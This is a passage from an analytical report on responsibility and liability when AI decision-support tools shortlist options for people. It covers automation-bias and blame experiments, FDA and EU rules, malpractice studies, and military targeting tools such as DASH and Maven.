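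These ratings rose and fell with the student's contribution, while those in the drone experiment changed only when a single action was left. The difference may come from the method, since the students tried two tools and rated how much they had relied on each, while the drone supervisors saw only one version and rated their responsibility for a crash. People who have never had six options may not notice the loss when a tool gives them only two.

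The students rated another person's responsibility 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than their own in every condition. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of ratings on a common scale before comparing them, and conclude that students judged others much as they judged themselves. The ratings can't show whether this is true, because the questions differed. Students rated how much they themselves had used the tool's advice, but for another person they rated whether a human "remains responsible for the classification process". A student could consistently say that she mostly followed the tool's advice and that the inspector is still responsible, since the first statement is about causal responsibility and the second may be about the inspector's role.

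### How observers judge people and AI advisers

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, avoided much of this ambiguity by asking separately about eight senses of responsibility. They ran two online experiments with about 200 Americans each. Every participant read eight short cases based on real defendants in Florida who had been assessed by COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In one experiment, a judge decided on bail after advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, the AI program or a judge made the decision. Each case ended by stating whether the defendant committed a new crime within two years.

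Participants held human advisers and decision-makers more responsible than AI ones for doing the task, overseeing it, having authority over it and having the skills for it. They rated people and AI about equally on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* takes almost the opposite view, that an AI system can have tasks but can't be a fitting target of blame.

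However, participants blamed the program about as little as they blamed a person. Blame and compensation received the lowest ratings for both AI and people. The highest ratings went to the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision. Participants expected this of AI decision-makers as much as of human ones, and of AI advisers only slightly less than of human advisers.

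When the AI only advised, Lima and colleagues asked participants about the adviser but not about the judge who followed the advice, so the experiment can't show whether a judge gets less blame for a wrong decision if a program recommended it. The judge also followed the advice in every case, so nobody rated an adviser whose advice the judge had rejected. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general, which could affect their views on both bail and AI.

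A 2023 study by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy comes closer to the operator's situation, because people rated both a driver and her car's warning system. They divided responsibility between the two when the system used AI, but not when it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both kinds of system as mere tools. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when she didn't. If observers judge other operators similarly, a controller would share the praise for a good switching plan with her tool and keep more of the blame for a bad one. That would fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, but the study used a story about a car, which is weak evidence about control rooms.

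An operator also has to consider whether people will blame her more for a harmful choice if she rejected the tool's advice than if she followed it. If they will, the threat of blame gives her a reason to accept advice she doubts. Researchers have put this question about blame to mock jurors in cases about physicians.

### Does accountability make people check the advice?

Organisations often hold operators accountable in the hope that they will check their tools. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether this works, using a simulated flight task. People held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This suggests that employers should hold operators accountable for the quality of their decisions. A physician held accountable mainly for how many scans she reads an hour has a reason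 to check her tools less.

An earlier study of professional pilots, by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues in 1998, found that those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show that making pilots feel accountable would make them more careful, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

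Checking also helps only if the operator can tell when the advice is wrong and can choose something else. The less accurate students in Douer and Meyer's experiments already gave their own judgement too much weight, and more pressure to think for themselves could have made their results worse. In the drone experiment, a supervisor with only one selectable action could have studied every reading and correctly concluded that the action would fail, but she could not have chosen another.

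## Who is liable in law when the chosen option causes harm?

If a cancer patient's family sues over heart damage from the chosen treatment, it generally has to show that somebody broke a legal duty or supplied a defective product. The physician, the hospital and the developer have different duties, which vary by country. In the United States, the developer's duties depend partly on whether its software counts as a medical device, which can depend on whether the software shows one treatment or several.

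### When software is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and many of them need its clearance or approval before sale. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

- **Inputs:** it does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart traces.
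- **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
- **Independent review:** its purpose is also to let the professional review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that reads chest scans fails the inputs condition, no matter how many diagnoses it lists. The cancer tool uses patient records, so it could qualify.

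In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA interpreted the recommendations condition as depending on the number of options, which Congress had not mentioned. Software that gave a physician a list of treatments, even a ranked one, could meet the condition, but software that gave one specific treatment plan could not, because the FDA thought it directed the physician instead of supporting her. The FDA argued that automation bias may be more likely with a single output, since a physician is more likely to accept it without considering other information. It also counted a risk score for a specific disease as a single output.

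According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics complained that developers had to build artificial choice into their tools even when clinical guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the FDA had added conditions with little basis in the statute.

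### The January 2026 revision

The FDA replaced its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives one specific output still fails the recommendations condition. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements. The table compares the two versions for software with no other disqualifying feature.

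| What the software gives the physician | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments, with time to review them | Not a device | Not a device |
| One antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | Device | No enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| A patient's long-term risk of heart disease | Device | No enforcement, on the same condition |
| The risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
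| An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | Device | Device |

The last two remain devices partly because the physician has too little time to review the advice. In 2022 the FDA treated urgency as a reason for software to fail both the recommendations condition and the independent-review condition. Urgency now counts only under the independent-review condition, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

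A decision not to enforce is weaker than an exemption. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FDA can withdraw such a decision for one product or a whole category, and developers may have to show better evidence for a single recommendation. The guidance is also not binding. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes it as unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

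The FDA also dropped its claim that a single output makes automation bias more likely. That claim was plausible, but the experiments with pilots and command-and-control tasks gave it little support. The FDA's remaining account of automation bias cites one source, a 2004 conference paper by Mary Cummings on time-critical systems.

The phrase "clinically appropriate" is hard to apply because the FDA explains it through examples, some of which seem to involve more than one reasonable option. In one example, software draws up a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, taking the patient's preferences into account. Preferences can change the plan only if more than one plan is medically acceptable. The FDA may mean that only one plan is appropriate once the patient's preferences are taken into account. In that case, the software has already weighed the patient's values in a way the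 physician can't see.

Each of the cancer tool's three treatments did best on a different criterion, so more than one was probably appropriate. The number of options shown still matters for choices of this kind, because a developer that showed only the treatment with the longest survival would have a weak claim to the new leniency.

### Does a list protect the patient?

When a developer's list of recommendations is exempt from FDA review, the physician becomes the main safeguard against the tool's errors. The legal test for the exemption is whether the software's purpose is to let her review its advice, regardless of whether she does.

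The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data it uses and which information about the patient is missing. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the cancer case, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of clinical studies, and the developer explains how it selected the studies and how many patients each included. A developer who followed this example would have disclosed the 500-patient rule. The FDA assumes that the physician has the time and training to assess those studies, but a physician with ten minutes for each patient doesn't have the time.

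A list can also meet the conditions without giving the physician a useful choice. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer whose program strongly favoured one drug had a reason to list two weaker ones beside it, which could act as decoys. The revision improves on this by removing the incentive where only one drug is appropriate. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one is appropriate, and a physician who sees one drug may never learn what the software rejected.

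None of this makes the physician legally responsible for the developer's mistakes. A patient can still sue the developer of software that isn't a device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer, but the developer of non-device software cannot use this defence. That makes little difference to most developers, since most medical software that the FDA reviews goes through a less demanding process. The family may still find it easier to sue the physician, because malpractice law is well established, while American courts have not settled when software counts as a product under product liability law.

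### Following or rejecting the advice

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that the physician owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Courts have traditionally judged breach by custom, comparing the physician's conduct with the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have. Some American jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either standard, a treatment that most physicians would have given is easier to defend.

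In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what this means for a physician who gets advice from an AI tool. The advice may be right or wrong for the patient, and the physician may follow or reject it. The table simplifies their analysis by assuming only two possible treatments, one of them standard.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | No injury | Injury; liable if the advised treatment was not standard |
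| **She rejects it** | Injury; liable if the treatment she chose instead was not standard | No injury |

On this analysis, the clinician's liability depends on whether the treatment she gave was standard, regardless of what the tool advised. Her safest course is to give standard care and use the tool only to confirm it. Patients would then lose much of the benefit of a tool that can detect when standard care is wrong for them.

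The standard of care may change as tools improve. Schmitz-Luhn and Chandler (2022), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Technology-Assisted Care in Neurodegenerative Disease*, compare a tool's recommendations to medical guidelines, which a physician may depart from if she has a medically plausible reason. They warn that a physician may follow a recommendation against her better judgement, because harm may be easier to justify if she followed it than if she departed from it. They add that she could also fall below the standard by refusing to use a tool that gives better results and that her profession has accepted.

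### What mock jurors thought

American juries often decide whether a physician acted reasonably, so a physician's risk of liability depends partly on what ordinary people think of rejecting AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356. Each person read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI tool. The tool advised either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

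In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Advice and response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
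|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The figure of about 6.1 comes from the paper's confidence intervals, because the printed average is a misprint.

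In the 2020 experiment, the tool's support raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the physician gave. A physician who gave the standard dose was rated 5.77 if the tool had advised it and 4.55 if the tool had advised the other dose. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 3.87. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.68 points, whatever the tool advised. If participants had judged as Price and colleagues expected courts to, the tool's support would have had no effect on the ratings.

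In the 2023 repeat, the Americans showed the same pattern much more weakly. The tool's support was worth 0.42 points and the standard dose was worth 0.29. The weaker pattern may reflect a change in public attitudes, but Tacconelli and colleagues also worded the question a little differently and excluded nearly half of their American participants, mostly for failing checks or not finishing.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that German physicians, like the Americans, considered both the tool's advice and standard care. The evidence that they considered standard care is thin. The physicians rated colleagues higher for accepting the tool's advice, but whether the dose was standard had no statistically significant effect on their ratings. With only 248 German physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect.

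Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so the gap between accepting and rejecting advice could mean that following a tool's advice protects physicians, that rejecting it exposes them, or both. A 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer.

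| | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist's chance of losing did not differ significantly from the no-AI group when the AI made the same mistake, but it was considerably higher when the AI had found what she missed. Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI's warnings were false alarms. This cut the share who sided with the patient from 73 to about 49 per cent in the brain-bleed case, and by much less in the cancer case. A hospital that doesn't track its tool's false alarms may therefore deprive its radiologists of a defence. A radiologist may rightly dismiss hundreds of warnings, yet a jury will hear mainly about the one she got wrong, which is one way an operator can become a moral crumple zone.

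All these studies measured first reactions to a short written case. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but the settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do. Radiologists disagree on who should answer for an AI tool's errors. In a European survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility and 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

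In all of these experiments, the tool gave a single answer. No one has tested how jurors would judge a physician who chose from a list. They might see any treatment on the list as one that the tool supported, which would protect her from the charge of rejecting its advice. But the patient's lawyer could point out that the same screen showed a safer treatment. If jurors penalised physicians for choosing a lower-ranked option, physicians would have a legal reason to pick the top one, and the list would work more like a single recommendation.

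### Oversight under the European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include many AI-based medical devices and AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. It is unclear whether GridOptions would qualify, since controllers use it to plan the next day's switching and it does not itself protect the grid. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, where the rules on the use of force apply.

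Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when people base decisions on the system's recommendations.

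Operators can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. A provider might try to meet this last duty with an on-screen warning, and the article doesn't explicitly require a test of whether operators catch wrong advice. The freedom to override is also of limited use to operators who have only a pseudo-choice, like the drone supervisors who could select only one action.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If these duties applied to the cancer tool, the developer would have to explain limits such as the 500-patient rule, and the hospital might have trouble showing that ten minutes per patient was enough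 support for the physician. Neither article sets a minimum number of options.

In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Authorities will then be able to fine companies that breach these duties, but the Act doesn't give an injured patient a claim for compensation.

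### Software as a defective product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

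An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Not having to prove carelessness matters most for errors that a program learns from its data. If the cancer tool had learned to leave out the fourth treatment despite careful testing, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the developer could still have to pay. The directive leaves manufacturers a general defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

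The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the physician should have noticed the error, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. It also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract. A warning to double-check every recommendation may affect how much safety people are entitled to expect, but a defective system is still defective if the physician doesn't follow the warning.

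Proving the defect may still be difficult. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how opaque tools make it hard to establish what caused an error and whether anyone was negligent. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. It must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a patient could try to use a breach of Article 14 to trigger this second presumption.

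In the cancer case, the family would argue that people are entitled to expect a tool not to conceal a safer drug. The developer could reply that the tool worked as designed and that no physician should treat its list as complete. It might also argue that the list is only information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. That argument seems weaker for software that calculates advice for a particular patient, but courts have not settled this.

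The directive does not govern claims that a physician or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs these claims.

### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

A December 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice concerns when the decision takes place. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

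Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

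The reasoning could extend to other tools whose output users nearly always follow. The regulation makes exceptions for some automated decisions, for example when the person affected gives explicit consent, but that person normally still has the right to ask for human intervention and contest the result.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to a shortlist. The physician made a real choice between three treatments, so she did not simply follow the tool. But the tool excluded the fourth treatment automatically, and no person reviewed that exclusion for this patient. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion was itself a decision. The judgment concerned a single score, so it doesn't answer this question. It also protects only people whose personal data the tool processes, so the residents of a town could not use it to challenge a switching plan.

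### Harms without a clear bearer

Most of these rules rely on a competent person to prevent the tool from causing harm. The FDA expects a physician who can review the advice, courts in malpractice cases judge her against other physicians, and the AI Act requires overseers who can reject the output. The Product Liability Directive and the SCHUFA ruling can also make the company behind the tool accountable, but only for certain kinds of harm.

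The directive covers death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes. If a switching plan causes a blackout, a bakery can't use the directive to recover a day's lost sales from the software's developer. It could sue the network company for negligence, but would probably fail if the controller and her employer had both been careful. The bakery would then depend on whatever compensation its country provides for power cuts.

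Some patients suffer a loss that courts may not recognise as an injury. Suppose a man receives the treatment that offers the longest survival and spends months with side effects he would not have accepted. If the treatment was standard and worked as expected, the physician was not negligent in choosing it. He may have a claim if she failed to tell him about an alternative, since patients generally have a right to be told about reasonable alternatives. But if the tool left the alternative out and she had no reason to know about it, that claim is also likely to fail.

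Claims are even harder to win when a system has a small influence on many people. Suppose that listing treatment X first raises the number of patients who get it from 40 in every 100 to 50, and that X injures everyone who gets it in a way the alternative would not have. The order of the list caused ten of the 50 injuries, but nobody can tell which ten. Each patient can show only a 20 per cent chance that the order made a difference, and an American civil court normally requires more than 50 per cent. All 50 could therefore lose a claim based on the order.

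## What remains of the final choice in military planning and targeting?

Commanders seldom write the plans they choose from. A planning staff prepares several alternatives, called courses of action, and compares them on criteria such as speed, expected losses and the risk of failure. Commanders were therefore choosing from shortlists long before software was involved, and they never saw a plan that nobody on the staff had thought of. Early software tools only ranked plans that officers had written, but recent ones also write the plans.

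### Ranking the staff's plans

*Explanations for a Decision Support System Based on MCDA* (Bélanger and Martel, 2006) describes an advisory tool, based on multicriterion decision aid (MCDA), that Canada's defence research agency developed for operations centres. The staff writes and scores the courses of action, the tool ranks them, and the commander decides. For operations against drug smugglers who enter Canadian airspace, an analyst turned the officers' concerns into 14 criteria, including cost, the likely loss of military personnel and collateral damage.

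The tool compares the plans two at a time. It measures support for the claim that plan 1 is at least as good as plan 2 by adding up the weights of the criteria on which plan 1 is better, equal or only slightly worse. It then applies a veto, which reduces that support to zero if plan 1 is far enough behind on any single criterion, however well it does on the others. A smaller shortfall removes part of the support. Suppose one way of intercepting a smuggler would lead to many more deaths than another. With a veto on loss of life, the deadlier plan can't outrank the safer one by being cheaper or simpler.

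Bélanger and Martel work through an example with three plans scored on three unnamed criteria, where higher scores are better. Suppose the criteria are crew safety, economy and flexibility.

| | Weight | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew safety | 0.33 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Economy | 0.13 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Flexibility | 0.54 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| **Net score** | | −1.07 | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Plan 1 is ahead of plan 2 on economy and flexibility, which would give it a support of 0.13 + 0.54 = 0.67. But it is 3 points behind on safety, and a deficit of 2.5 points or more triggers the veto, so its support against plan 2 is zero. Plan 2 has a support of 0.33 against plan 1, all from safety. A plan's net score is its total support against the other plans minus their total support against it. Plan 3 has the highest net score.

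Much of this order depends on value judgements. Without the veto, plan 1 would come just ahead of plan 2, with net scores of −0.40 and −0.42. If safety and flexibility swapped weights, plan 2 would come first. Bélanger and Martel expect commanders to weigh the criteria differently, and they let the tool's users choose the criteria and thresholds. This avoids much of what McDougall disliked about Watson for Oncology.

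The net score only compares the plans on the list, so a plan can come first even when all of them are bad. None of the 14 criteria covers the effect of an interception on relations with another country. Users without training in the method cared little about how it worked and wanted to know why the ranking was the best compromise, so Bélanger and Martel designed short texts that list the criteria for and against each plan. These texts also cover only the plans that someone entered.

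### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software generated the options. After the first sprint, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), a notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory, quoted a colonel who said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time".

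The second sprint, in July, covered "match effectors", the step of finding the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone has already identified. Six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools for it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

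That is about 300 solutions per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, although the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 300 solutions were invalid, an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to find the 90 bad ones. In practice, a person or program has to shorten the list first, as TenneT's software does for its grid controllers, and the commander then depends on which solutions were kept.

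In the third sprint, in September, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft to another base. Henley (2026) reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

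This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Henley gives no figures for the other tools and does not explain who judged the plans or how many there were. She also quotes an imprecise claim that the tools were "up to 90%" faster, when a cut from 19 minutes to less than one saves about 95 per cent. The speed advantage is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but the comparison of quality is much less certain.

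Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the organisers of the third sprint observed no invented or irrelevant output, but that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other Air Force tests. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives an official's example, in which a tool failed to pick the right sensor for the weather. The third sprint was a poor test of whether the tools still made this error, because its simulation could not fully include weather and the organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand. The official said that people would have to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. Reviewers could easily miss an error such as the choice of a sensor that can't see through cloud, though they would notice at once if a plan sent tanks on an air mission.

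### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and prioritise targets. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. US military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not released their findings.

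The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Maven's role is less certain. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a Bloomberg report that Maven enabled the coordinated attack on 1,000 targets on the first day, and that Palantir later changed the system to re-examine its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. Keating thinks outdated data probably led to the strike on the school. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven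 had proposed the school as a target, but these reports do not establish that it did.

If outdated data was the cause, the officer who approved the strike was in much the same position as the grid controller in the blackout example, who chose a plan based on an old line rating. The strike data was probably easier to check than a line rating, though, because the school had a website. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A faster tool therefore sends more targets to a profession with fewer people to check them.

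### The false report about a Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, a person made the error with a chatbot's help and passed it on to people who didn't know a chatbot had been used. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulated in the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it.

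Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays further details from CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo. The system combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

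CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, which may be true of the analyst, but the officers preparing the boarding trusted what looked like a colleague's work. The standard format gave them no sign that a machine was involved, so a warning about relying too much on machines would not have helped them. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts are under pressure to produce reports faster.

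A human check stopped the operation. Nobody has explained publicly what prompted the check, so it could have been routine procedure or luck.

### The approval button

Two days before CNN published its story, five witnesses testified to Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics.

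Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reports. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Chapa added that small changes in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation.

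Feldstein cautioned against treating AI as the source of every problem. If commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a limit that people set. The most important choice then comes before anyone sees a target, and the officer at the screen may have had no part in it.

### The case for the tools

Defenders of the tools compare them with what staffs can do unaided. In Henley's account, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the DASH team, gives the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions. Each direction carries different risks and needs different support, such as refuelling aircraft or attacks on air defences. Software can work out many of these combinations where a staff with 19 minutes can work out only a few, and the commander can keep several open as the situation changes. Ohlund stresses that people still make the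 final decisions. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools' output as roughly "80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point.

People also pick wrong targets without AI, as in a 2021 American strike in Kabul, because analysts had misread what they saw. Feldstein told the commission that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images. Software that compared old and new images of Minab might have drawn attention to the wall between the school and the base. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have a second AI system challenge every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the staff is still considering it.

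These are good arguments for using software in planning, but they support leaving the final choice to a commander only if she has time to use what the software produces. A commander with ten well-made plans and an hour to compare them probably has a better choice than one whose staff brings her two. The same software could instead send her ten times as many targets and leave her less time for each.

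### Seconds per target and options nobody generated

The War on the Rocks article divides 24 hours by the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the average interval between strikes, and no single officer decided them all. If 50 teams had shared the work, each would have had 72 minutes per strike, and planners may have approved many of the targets well before the war. We can't tell from the total number of strikes how many targets each person reviewed, or for how long.

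Testimony about an earlier system, Lavender, is more direct. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that, early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the program, which identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The magazine's sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account.

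Even a far more accurate tool would be hard to supervise at scale. Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 targets, 10 of them wrong, and 50 officers review 20 each. About 41 of the 50 will see no wrong targets. They will learn from experience that approving everything works, and an officer who does get a wrong target will have had no practice at recognising one. Offering her more options may not help either. In the targeting simulation by Rovira and colleagues, seeing several recommendations gave people little protection from the tool's errors.

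Decision-support tools are most likely to omit the option not to strike. In the second DASH sprint, the task was to find the best weapon to destroy an identified target. A tool that lists 300 ways to do this still omits the option of leaving the target alone, and the long list can make a narrow choice look wide. The commander can still reject every option, but the tool gives her no estimate of what would happen if she did. An interface that presents the decision as a choice of weapon may also act as the kind of moral buffer Cummings described.

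The commission opened its hearing with a case in which holding fire was right. In Kirkuk in 2004, the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that classified the car as a threat because of the gunfire would have been wrong, even though the evidence was good.

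In another example, from War on the Rocks, the facts are clear but the choice depends on values. Intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in talks with a faction that is exploring a ceasefire, the building is near an important cultural site, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A tool that scores plans on losses, cost and the chance of success would leave out most of what the policy adviser must weigh.

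### What policy and law require of the person who decides

The Pentagon last revised its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. Those who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

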